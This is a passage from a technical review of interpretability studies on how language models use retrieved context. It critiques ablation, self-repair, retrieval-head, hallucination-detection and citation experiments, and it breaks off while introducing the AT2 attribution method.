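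A larger JSD shows that masking these heads changes the response more than masking random heads does. It doesn't show that they carry information from the context, since masking a head that helps keep the text grammatical also changes the response. The comparison would be fairer if the random heads came from the same layers as the top ten and masking them changed the residual stream by the same amount. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses this kind of control for a vision model, comparing each intervention with a perturbation of equal size at the same place.

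A more direct test, which Li and colleagues do not report, would be to mask the heads first and then delete the top-ranked sentence. If the sentence affects the answer through those heads, deleting it should change the answer much less than it does with no heads masked. Masking ten random heads instead should leave the effect of the deletion about the same.

### Ablating one component at a time

For the second test, Li and colleagues ablated each head and each MLP layer in turn and measured how much context attribution accuracy fell. They report that ablating components with higher JSD scores caused larger drops, but they do not report a correlation. They ran this test only on Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their four main models, and only on TyDi QA, the dataset with the shortest contexts.

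Attribution accuracy is a coarse measure here because it changes only if a different sentence takes first place. In the Ratata example, where one sentence dominated, ablating a component that carried 90% of that sentence's effect would still leave the sentence in first place. Measuring how much the sentence's score falls would be more sensitive and would need no labels.

The sample is also small for ranking 364 components. With 440 questions, each question accounts for 0.23 percentage points of accuracy, so differences among the weaker components could easily be noise. Li and colleagues don't say whether the damaged model scored the original answer or wrote a new one. If it wrote a new one, a drop in accuracy could reflect a different answer rather than a lost link to the context.

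### Turning components down

The third test is the most ambitious, because it tries to improve the answers. Li and colleagues scaled down the top five heads and MLP layers in Qwen2-7B on HotpotQA:

| Setting | Hallucination rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 13.4% | 76.1 |
| Top five heads and MLP layers scaled down | 8.2% | 75.9 |
| Random five scaled down | 12.7% | 69.4 |

F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. A hallucination here is an answer that contradicts the correct one although the attributed context contained it. Li and colleagues multiply each component's output by

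$$0.7 + 0.3 \times \mathrm{sigmoid}(G), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(G) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-G}},$$

where $G$ is the component's semantic gain. They describe the factor as close to 0.7 when $G$ is below zero. That can't be right, because $G$ is a difference between two cosine similarities and can't go below $-2$ or above 2:

| Semantic gain $G$ | Factor |
|---|---|
| −2 (lowest possible) | 0.736 |
| −0.4 | 0.820 |
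| 0 | 0.850 |
| 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 2 (highest possible) | 0.964 |

Real gains are mostly near zero. They add up to about 1 over all attention and MLP layers, so the average gain in a model with 28 of each is about 0.02, which gives a factor of 0.851. The formula therefore shrinks nearly every selected component by about the same 15%. According to a note beside the results, however, the factor is 0.7 when $G$ is negative, a 30% cut. Readers can't tell which version produced the results.

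It is also unclear how the gate gets its value of $G$. Semantic gain is defined only for whole layers, so a single head would have to use its layer's value. Semantic gain measures movement towards the token the model wrote. If the code computes it from a hallucinated answer, a component that pushes towards the error gets a higher gain, and the gate weakens that component less.

Li and colleagues say they selected 200 HotpotQA samples on which Qwen2-7B had not given a truthful response, but this is hard to reconcile with the unmodified model's hallucination rate of 13.4% and F1 of 76.1. The rates also don't give whole numbers of answers out of 200, since 13.4%, 8.2% and 12.7% would be 26.8, 16.4 and 25.4 answers. The figures may be averages over several runs, or they may come from the 1,000 HotpotQA questions in the main evaluation. The sample size affects how strong the evidence is, because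 on 200 items the improvement is about ten answers.

The improvement also doesn't show up in F1. If 5.2% of the answers had gone from wrong to right, F1 should have risen by up to five points, but it fell by 0.2. Other answers may have got worse. Or, if Li and colleagues ran the attribution again after scaling, the attributed sentence may have changed for some wrong answers, so they no longer counted as hallucinations.

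Even taken at face value, the result fits the theory poorly. If the located components bring evidence from the context into the answer, weakening them should produce more answers that contradict the context, but it produced fewer. Weakening random components also lowered F1 by 6.7 points, while weakening the located ones barely lowered it. Depth may explain the difference in F1. The located components are mostly in later layers, while a random selection includes early ones, and McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers does a lot of damage even though those layers contribute almost nothing directly to the prediction. Li and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across random selections, so the larger drop could also be due to a single unlucky selection.

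### Self-repair

A more general weakness of ablation is that the rest of the model can compensate for the missing component. McGrath and colleagues distinguish a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the answer token's logit, which is its score before the softmax. The total effect is how much ablating the component changes that logit once later components have responded. Compensation can make the total effect smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation can also break later components that rely on the missing output.

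In a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, replacing an attention layer's output often lowered the top token's score by less than the layer had contributed, because later layers compensated. McGrath and colleagues tested this on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one attention layer at a time. When they replaced layer 18's output, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's score, lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score.

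Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same thing for single heads on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. The amount repaired varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's contribution, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's score.

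Part of the repair needs no reaction from any component. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, and removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. If that size is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ afterwards, and no later component changes, the token's score changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}}.$$

If the score is 10, a head adds 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so normalisation alone restores 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. Zeroing causes the problem most reliably. For one head they examined, zeroing shrank the residual stream on every token in the sample, while resample ablation shrank it on 91%.

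The rescaling also affects Li and colleagues' masking test. If masking makes the residual stream smaller, the rescaling increases the differences between all the tokens' scores, which changes the next-token distribution. JSD reflects that change even if masking removed no information from the context.

Specific heads also compensate for removed components. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the small model GPT-2 predicts "Mary", and three heads do most of the copying of that name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, but Mary's lead of 2.57 over John fell by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual ablations added together.

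A backup head like this can look irrelevant if it is the only head ablated. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of ablating each head with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking picked out the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed on the intact model. The method needs an initial set of main heads, which a ranking like ARC-JSD's could supply.

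In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating units were opposing the ablated one all along, and that ablation releases this opposition rather than switching the units on. They place every replacement value on one scale, where the normal output is $+1$, the output for the opposite answer is $-1$ and the midpoint is 0. In the Tuesday example, mean ablation is a dose of 0, patching from the Friday document is $-1$, and zeroing the head is $-5$, far beyond anything either document would produce.

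If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a later unit's contribution should change linearly with the dose rather than jump at a threshold. For doses between $+1$ and $-1$, the change was linear in 68 of the 81 units they tested in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 52 of the 68 opposed the ablated signal. This is good evidence against a threshold in those units, but they studied a single true-or-false task and chose units whose output favours or suppresses words about truth. Whether later units respond linearly or at a threshold, ablation understates what a component did in the intact model, by an amount that depends on the replacement value.

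How well a model compensates for removed heads also depends on its size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed name-copying heads in six Pythia models trained on the same data. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the correct name's lead. The 410-million-parameter model compensated for the entire loss and ended slightly above its original lead. The 12-billion-parameter model recovered only 0.12, so its lead fell by 0.38.

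In the three smallest models, which have up to 1.4 billion parameters, other attention heads made up most of the loss that remained after the heads that suppress the name had reduced their suppression. Li and colleagues ablated single components in Qwen2-1.5B, which is about the size of the largest of these models. The comparison is loose because the model family and task were different, but a small drop in their test is poor evidence that a component doesn't matter. Large drops are more trustworthy, because self-repair usually hides damage instead of creating it.

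### A stress test for claims about heads

Suppose an ablation does cause a large, specific drop. The head matters, but for what? Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, published a stress test for such claims in June 2026. It applies four criteria:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages one kind of task more than others.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
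- **Same-prompt repair:** after removing the head, putting its original output back repairs the damage.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** copying its output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the first prompt's task.

Quirke tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and times, with factual recall as a control. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, removing a set of five heads clearly damaged performance on the intended task and did much less damage to the other tasks. A classifier could identify the type of task from the outputs of the selected heads with 76–93% accuracy.

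Transfer failed. The full test covered about eight of the 15 combinations that exclude factual recall, and no head or set of heads passed it. In the table, a repair share of 1 means that restoring the head's output while the model reads the prompt undoes all the damage. The last column shows how much the transfer raised the log-probability of the answer to the first prompt's task:

| Model and task | Layer and head | Share repaired | Effect of transfer |
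|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0, 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | 0, 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8, 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6, 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25, 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

Quirke copied the output of the Qwen head from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them, and the answer one would get by adding became more probable. But in the control, copying from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised the log-probability by even more, 1.338. Answers in the wrong format also became more probable. The head had therefore carried over something general about the first prompt rather than the instruction to add.

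A failed transfer doesn't prove that the model has no portable signal. Quirke checked the method on a signal known to be reusable, a direction in the residual stream that represents a task. Adding it raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but did nothing when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task. The transfer test requires overriding an explicit request. Quirke also trained a tiny model three times, and an override worked in one of the three versions. The main tests used only 25 questions per task type, and Quirke did not test whether MLP layers or larger groups of components carry the signal.

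The Qwen head shows that ARC-JSD's component ranking can miss heads that act before the answer. Restoring this head's output at the answer's positions repaired only 6% of the damage, so it has its effect while the model reads the prompt. Li and colleagues score components only at the positions where the model predicts the answer. A head that matters earlier can affect the ranking only through other components, so its own score doesn't reflect that earlier contribution.

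By Quirke's criteria, Li and colleagues have some evidence of necessity and, through the logit lens, of decodability, but they did not test repair or transfer. The library example could easily be adapted into a transfer test for context attribution. A researcher would run the model on two documents that differ only in the day, Tuesday or Friday, and copy a head's output from the Friday run into the Tuesday run. If the answer changes to "Friday", the head carried information about the day. As a control, the researcher would copy the head's output from a reworded document that still says Tuesday, which should not change the answer. The Tuesday and Friday documents have the same length, so no text changes position.

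## What other studies find about context-reading heads and fact-recalling layers

Much of the research on how models use retrieved documents assumes that attention heads read the context and MLP layers recall facts from the weights. Li and colleagues call this a "well-known agreement" and rely on it in their experiment on turning components down. Researchers who located such components by other methods found good evidence for the role of attention heads but much weaker evidence for the role of MLP layers.

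### Heads that copy from the context

The best-known evidence for context-reading heads comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks about it. One needle recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. A head copies a token if its largest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model writes that same token next. The head's retrieval score is

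$$\frac{\text{number of needle tokens the head copies}}{\text{number of tokens in the needle}}.$$

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They call a head a retrieval head if its average is above 0.1. In models from four families, 3–6% of heads qualified, and 45–73% never copied anything. Fine-tuned models mostly kept the retrieval heads of the model they started from, with correlations above 0.8 between the two sets of scores. Between families, the correlation was below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute the low correlation to different training, but it would be low anyway, because heads at the same position in different families don't correspond to each other.

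Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. With only the strongest heads masked, a model might give part of the answer, mentioning the sandwich but leaving out the park. With more masked, it made up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

The effect also appears with more realistic questions. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about recent news articles, so that Mistral-7B could not have learned the answers in training. Masking retrieval heads lowered F1 by 9.2% and 23.1%, presumably for two different numbers of masked heads. On three benchmarks, masking also lowered the model's scores when it reasoned step by step, but made little difference when it gave only an answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that the short answers came from memory. That can't be the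 whole explanation, because GSM8K, one of the three benchmarks, consists of school maths problems whose numbers appear only in the question. Perhaps the model got so few of these right without reasoning that masking could not lower its score much.

The retrieval score detects only literal copying. In the mosquito example, a head's score would not rise if it read "a pair of wings" and helped the model write "two". Li and colleagues make this objection too, and present ARC-JSD as a way to study answers that paraphrase their sources.

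Some studies identify context-reading heads without requiring them to copy text. *DySCO* (2026), a decoding method for long contexts, picks heads by how much attention they pay to the relevant text when the model processes the question. *AttnComp* (2025), a method for shortening contexts, measured attention before the model had written anything and found that certain heads in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B attend most to the relevant evidence. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, rank heads without labelled evidence, using how far each head's output departs from what its average attention over a large body of text would predict. Heads already known for using the context rank near the top.

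### Active heads change from token to token

A retrieval score is an average, so it can miss heads that matter only occasionally. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which heads were copying at each step. Their needle was a "magic word" made of random characters, which no model could know from training. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads copied per step, but 238 did so at least once. Typically, fewer than half of the heads active at one token were still active at the next.

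Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of heads misses most of the active ones, even if the list is long. Their own numbers show the opposite. They measure overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. If $n$ heads are active and $m$ of them are on a list of 100, then

$$J = \frac{m}{n + 100 - m} \le \frac{m}{100}.$$

With an average of 12.97 active heads, the average similarity can't exceed 0.13 even if every active head is on the list. The reported average is 0.1236, so on average at least 12.36 of the 12.97 active heads, or 95%, must have been on it. By the same arithmetic, about two thirds were among the top 20. Which heads are active varies, but almost all of them come from a pool of about a tenth of the model's heads.

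To test whether the active heads matter, Lin and colleagues found the heads that were copying at each step, masked them and had the model predict the token again. This ruined performance on the needle test, while masking the same average number of top-ranked fixed heads or random heads did far less damage. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first mask removes every head that is copying at that moment and the others leave some in place. The model also had to reproduce the whole random string, which magnifies small errors. If the string has 20 tokens, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will get the whole string right only 36% of the time.

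In another, more informative experiment, they masked increasing numbers of the active heads. Other heads then began to copy, including between 4.5 and 7 of the top 20 fixed heads on average. This only partly compensated for the masking, and accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20 active heads.

Lin and colleagues also tried using five heads to decide which parts of a HotpotQA context should stay visible to the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the heads again at each step gave exactly the right answer to 45.6% of questions, compared with 39.8% for five fixed heads and 27.2% for random ones. Three other models improved by only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points over fixed heads, and Llama-3.2-3B did 4.4 points better with fixed heads. A fixed list is therefore a decent approximation for most of these models.

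ARC-JSD could also rank a head that supplies one decisive name too low, because it adds up each head's score over the whole answer, and the published heatmaps then average over many questions. The method already computes a value for every token, so it could just as easily list the top heads for "Tuesday" alone.

### Heads chosen by their contribution to the answer

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) selects heads by their contribution to the prediction, because attention weights don't show what a head copies. It measures this contribution with AttnLRP, which uses one backward pass through the model to divide the answer token's score among the components that produced it. A head's relevance $R^h$ is the sum of the positive shares it receives.

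They compared two conditions. In one, the model reads a document with a false answer and repeats it. In the other, it has no document and gives the true answer from memory. For each head they computed

$$D^h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{document}}\left[R^h(\text{false answer})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no document}}\left[R^h(\text{true answer})\right].$$

The 100 heads with the highest values are the "in-context heads", and the 100 with the lowest are the "parametric heads". Each group makes up roughly 10–15% of the heads in the models tested (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B).

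Kahardipraja and colleagues found that removing 20 heads from the group expected to matter lowered Llama's recall (how much of the correct answer appears in the response) by 14% to 64%, depending on the setting. Removing all 100 heads in the group lowered it by 44% to 69%, while removing random heads made almost no difference. They chose the heads using one dataset, NQ-Swap, and the effect also appeared on another, TriviaQA.

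They also repeated the test with heads chosen by their attention weights, following Wu and colleagues. Removing 20 in-context heads did about as much damage as removing 100 heads chosen this way. This is the best evidence in these studies that attention alone is a poor guide to which heads matter. The in-context heads fall into two types. Task heads, mostly in the middle layers, process the instruction, and retrieval heads in later layers copy the answer.

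A poster for *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* also reports that the retrieval heads can be used to reliably distinguish answers taken from the context from answers recalled from memory, and to locate the answer in the text. This would be very useful when the context and the weights agree, because removing a sentence can't settle where an answer came from in that case. But Kahardipraja and colleagues found the in-context heads using documents that contradict the model's memory, so the method still needs to be tested on cases where the two agree.

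The model needs the parametric attention heads to answer from memory, which is evidence against the idea that only MLP layers recall facts. Removing these heads makes answers worse when the model has no document but barely affects them when it has one. When the document is false, removing them makes the model follow it slightly more often.

Kahardipraja and colleagues describe these heads as storing relational knowledge, but the ablation doesn't show that. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, an MLP layer could recall "Canberra" at the word "Australia". A head would then have to move it to the end of the prompt, because only heads move information between positions. Removing that head would block the answer even though an MLP layer had stored the fact. Because the study scored only heads, its results can't show whether these heads store facts or only move them.

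### A divergence across one layer or across two contexts

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) wanted to detect hallucinations in which the model contradicts or adds to a correct retrieved document. They gave each attention head an external-context score and each MLP layer a parametric score.

A head's external-context score at a token is calculated as follows:

1. Take the 10% of context tokens to which the head pays most attention.
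2. Average the model's final-layer vectors for those tokens.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the final-layer vector of the current token.

The score is high if the model is writing something similar to what the head attends to, but it doesn't show whether the head caused the similarity.

The parametric score of MLP layer $\ell$ at token $n$ applies the logit lens to the residual stream just before and just after the layer:

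$$\mathcal{P}_n^{\ell} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(\mathrm{lens}(x_n^{\mathrm{mid},\ell}),\; \mathrm{lens}(x_n^{\ell})\big).$$

ARC-JSD uses the same divergence and the same lens to answer a different question. Sun and colleagues compare two points in one run, to see how much the layer changed the prediction. Li and colleagues compare the same layer's output in two runs, to see how much it depends on a sentence. In the library example, the two scores would come out like this:

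| What the MLP layer does | Across one layer (ReDeEP) | Across two contexts (ARC-JSD) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls "Canberra" from the weights | high | low |
| Strengthens "Tuesday" after a head has copied it | high | high |
| Writes almost nothing, but in a direction that depends on the document | low | high |

The second row is a problem for ReDeEP. If a layer raises "Tuesday" from 0.3 to 0.9, with only one alternative, the score is 0.205 nats regardless of where the word came from. Sun and colleagues would count all of it as parametric knowledge, although the day came from the document. In the third row, ARC-JSD misleads because the lens doesn't account for the size of an output read on its own. ReDeEP avoids this by applying the lens to the whole stream, where a small output makes little difference.

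Neither study combines the two scores, but they would work better together. A layer that changes the prediction a lot, and changes it the same way when the document is missing, is a good candidate for recalling facts.

### What ReDeEP found about hallucinations

Sun and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people marked the hallucinations. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had a higher average external-context score on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. Such a widespread difference probably reflects the response as a whole, because every head's score uses the same vector for the current token, so all the scores rise when the response stays close to the document.

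To narrow the set of heads, they identified "copying heads" from the weights alone, by checking whether each head tends to make the tokens it attends to more probable. Heads that copied more strongly tended to have larger gaps between truthful and hallucinated responses, with a correlation of 0.41.

The later MLP layers had higher parametric scores on hallucinated responses, and Sun and colleagues conclude that these layers add too much remembered material. Another of their comparisons casts doubt on this, because scores were lower for truthful responses to questions that the model could also answer without a document. If the score measured recall, it should be high for these responses, since the model has a fact to recall. Perhaps late MLP layers just change the prediction more when the model is unsure.

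Sun and colleagues then tested truthful responses by replacing the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplying the output of five MLP layers by ten. The correct response was less probable after either intervention than after the same treatment of neighbouring heads or layers. These neighbours are a better control than the random heads in Li and colleagues' masking test because they are matched for position. But a tenfold increase is far beyond anything the model would do by itself, so the second test shows that the answer is sensitive to these layers without showing what they contribute.

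As a detector, ReDeEP adds up the MLP scores and subtracts the head scores, with fitted weights. The table gives the AUROC on RAGTruth for the better of its two versions and for the best of the competing detectors:

| Model | ReDeEP | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.709 |

On a second dataset the lead was larger, between 0.03 and 0.12. In five of the six comparisons, the better version was the one that divides the text into chunks and uses a separate embedding model to compare them. Some of its accuracy therefore comes from outside the language model and is weak evidence about that model's heads.

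ReDeEP also leaves out other influences on a token, such as the question and the earlier words of the answer. TPA, a method presented at ACL in 2026, splits a token's probability more finely, among seven sources. This is a reasonable response to the gap, but it doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity about "Tuesday", because an MLP layer's share still has to be traced back to the input that produced it.

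### The right passage and the wrong answer

Wu and colleagues reported that when a model made up an answer to a needle-in-a-haystack question, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which contains nothing to retrieve. Checking where these heads attend might therefore reveal hallucinations.

Sun and colleagues found that this often fails. They took hallucinated responses, found the passage that received the most attention while the model was generating the error, and asked GPT-4o whether that passage was the one that exposed the error. In 77.5% of cases it was, so the model had attended to the right text and still contradicted it or gone beyond it. They suspect that other heads suppress the information the copying heads retrieve, but they did not test this. The two results don't conflict, because a needle question only requires the model to find and repeat a sentence,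 while many RAGTruth tasks require it to summarise or combine information.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, followed information further through the model, mainly in Llama-3-8B. They built what they call attribution graphs:

1. Replace each MLP layer with a transcoder, a trained substitute whose output is a sum of a small number of learned features.
2. Hold all attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run. Everything that remains is linear, so each result splits exactly into contributions.
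3. Add up the contributions by token position, which gives a network of arrows between tokens.

They compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three multi-hop datasets. Correct answers had graphs with longer paths and more connections, and relied less on any single token. They also had a larger share of their activity in about layers 8 to 18 of 32, while incorrect answers had more in the early layers.

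Some of these correlations may only reflect the length of the text. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the length of the longest path depends on how much text there is. If wrong answers tend to be shorter or longer than correct ones, their graphs will differ for that reason alone. The graphs are also built from the attention weights, so they can't show why a head attended to the wrong passage.

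Guo and colleagues next used 667 questions whose contexts mix supporting and irrelevant passages. When the model answered correctly, the question's words contributed more to one another in the first eight layers. When it answered incorrectly, the question contributed more directly to answer words that also appear in the context. They interpret such errors as the model matching text to the question before processing the question's meaning.

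To test this, they changed the attention weights while the model was running. In early layers, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and attention to the documents by 0.5. In later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated text by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This is more direct evidence than the graphs, but they made all three changes at once and appear to have used the same 667 questions in which they had found the pattern. They also describe the third change as attention from the question to the generated text. They presumably mean the reverse, because the question comes first and these models can't attend to later tokens.

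The three studies that intervened to reduce errors didn't all change attention in the same direction. Guo and colleagues weakened early attention to the documents. Sun and colleagues strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late MLP layers, and GPT-4o judged the responses more truthful. Li and colleagues weakened heads and MLP layers together and reported fewer hallucinations. All three could be right, since they changed different layers in different models, but together they don't support a simple rule that reading more from the context makes answers more faithful.

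### Citations written alongside the answer

Ideally, a model's citation would come from the same process that found the answer. Van Dort and Heuss examined what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B cites a document. They gave the model short factual questions with one document each, and instructed it to cite that document only if it had used it. Each question appeared twice. For example, the question about Uganda's capital came once with "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form.

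They then patched internal outputs from one run into the other and measured how much the model preferred an opening bracket, which begins a citation, to a full stop. If $d$ is the difference between the two tokens' scores, a patch gets

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}},$$

which is 0 if it changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the citation.

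The first step happens in the first MLP layer, at the word "Uganda" in the document. The effect then appears at "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet swapping the vector at that one word is enough to restore or break the citation. The vector seems to encode that the document mentions the same name. Many heads and MLP layers between layers 10 and 20 pass this information on, and a few later ones determine whether the bracket appears.

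Corrupting head 8 in layer 15 alone removed more than 60% of the preference for citing. Restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%. One would expect this if the model needs several components together.

The vector at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive, though one would expect a strong effect there if the model cited the document because the answer came from it. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the citation may come from matching names, in a process that runs in parallel with answering. Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, in which a few planted words redirected citations, fits this well.

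The inference has two weaknesses, though. van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may share more components than they appear to. The irrelevant documents also appear to be about other subjects and, if so, the model could always decide correctly by matching names. Testing the model on a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would show whether it relies on the name alone.

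Scaling the components up or down confirms that they control citing. Multiplying the relevant components by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, and multiplying others by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations. But on the full set of questions, scaling up produced more citations of relevant documents and slightly more of irrelevant ones. On HotpotQA, it raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%. The components seem to affect how likely the model is to cite more than which documents it cites.

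ARC-JSD adds up the divergence over every token in an answer, including any citation brackets. Deleting a sentence that mentions Uganda could make the bracket less likely and so raise that sentence's score, even if the model already knew the capital. Leaving citation marks out of the sum would avoid this.

### How far the studies can be compared

| Study | How it picks components | Models | Intervention | Result |
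|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Output changes when the top sentence is missing | Qwen2, Gemma2 | Mask 10 heads | Response changes more than with random heads |
| Wu and colleagues | Head's top attention is on the token being copied | Llama-2, Mistral, Yi, Qwen1.5 | Mask up to 50 or more heads | Needle test fails |
| Lin and colleagues | The same, at each token | Five models, 3B–13B | Mask the heads active at that token | Needle test fails with fewer heads |
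| Kahardipraja and colleagues | Contribution with a document minus contribution without | Llama-3.1, Mistral, Gemma-2 | Remove 20 or 100 heads | Answers from the document or from memory suffer, depending on the group |
| Sun and colleagues | Copying tendency (heads); change across the layer (MLP) | Llama-2-7B | Noise in 32 heads; 5 MLP layers times ten | Correct responses become less probable |
| Guo and colleagues | Contributions between tokens | Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B | Reweight attention | Accuracy up 5.1 points |
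| van Dort and Heuss | Patching between relevant and irrelevant documents | Llama-3.1-8B | Scale components | More or fewer citations |

Like ARC-JSD, these studies find that heads in the middle and later layers use the context, but they differ on which layers do this most. In Qwen2-7B, *AttnComp* found the most relevant attention in the middle layers, while Li and colleagues found most of the high-scoring heads in Qwen2 in higher layers. Much of this difference is probably due to the token positions they examine. *AttnComp* measures attention before the model starts to answer. Li and colleagues examine only the answer tokens, where the retrieval heads of Kahardipraja and colleagues do their copying. Studies that include the prompt also find important steps in much earlier layers, such as the marking of "Uganda" in the first layer.

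The number of heads counted as context-reading depends almost entirely on the definition. Wu and colleagues get 3–6% with a threshold they chose, Kahardipraja and colleagues fix the number at 100, and Lin and colleagues count 238 in one model when a single copied token is enough to qualify. ARC-JSD scores every head without a cut-off. None of these figures is therefore evidence for or against another. One could compare the lists of heads instead. Li and colleagues and Kahardipraja and colleagues both used Gemma-2-9B, so counting how many of the top 100 heads appear on both lists would take very little work.

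There is strong evidence that some heads read the context. Three groups removed such heads, choosing them in different ways or at different moments, and the model became worse at giving facts that only the document could supply. Removing random heads had much less effect. But the parametric heads show that a model also depends on attention to answer from memory.

MLP layers plausibly recall facts, but these studies don't establish that they do. ReDeEP's parametric score can't distinguish recalling a fact from strengthening one that a head has just copied. In the citation study, MLP layers clearly process information from the document. A fairer test would score MLP layers as Kahardipraja and colleagues score heads, by their contribution with and without a document. It would then remove the layers that contribute most to answers from memory. If heads read the context and MLP layers recall facts,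 the model should then lose most of its ability to answer without a document but still be able to copy answers from one.

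## Predicting removal effects from attention weights

Methods that remove text often have to run the model dozens of times for each answer. The model already computes attention weights while it writes the answer, so if these could predict the effect of removing a sentence, attribution would need almost no extra computation. A plain average over all heads predicts this effect well for some models and badly for others. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) replaced the average with a weighted sum and learned each head's weight from the measured effects of removing text.

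### Why raw attention misleads

Token $j$ contributes $A_{ij} f(x_j)$ to a head's output at position $i$, where $f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O$ is the token's transformed vector. The size of this contribution, $A_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$, depends on both the attention weight and the vector's length. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on a full stop and 0.2 on "Tuesday", and the transformed vectors have lengths 0.5 and 5. Although the full stop gets four times the attention, its contribution has size 0.4, while that of "Tuesday" has size 1.0.

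In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found that heads in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, attend strongly to the marker that separates two passages but take only short vectors from it. Across the model, attention to this marker and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69. BERT also has shorter vectors for common words. A word's frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only at 0.06 with the attention it received. Vector length isn't enough to predict the effect of removal either, since a long vector can point in a direction that has no bearing on the answer.

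Averaging over heads is another problem, because most heads do something other than retrieve the answer. *RCStat* (2025) gives an example from one layer of a model. The best head attended precisely to the tokens of the correct number, the worst attended mostly to irrelevant tokens, and the average of all heads included several unrelated tokens along with the number.

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains a model's behaviour. According to Kadem and Zheng, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found that removing strongly attended tokens often changed little. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to what the model did, and that only intervention can test faithfulness. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry describe Serrano and Smith's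 result more favourably to attention, saying that it did predict the effect of zeroing a weight, but that gradients predicted it better. Jain and Wallace's objection is not decisive for context attribution, because the weights the model actually used could still predict what a removal will do, even if other weights might have produced the same answer.

### One learned weight per head

The method is called AT2, short for Attribution with Attention. For each head $h$ in layer $\ell$, it adds up the attention to all tokens of a source $s$ and averages over the tokens of the answer $R$:

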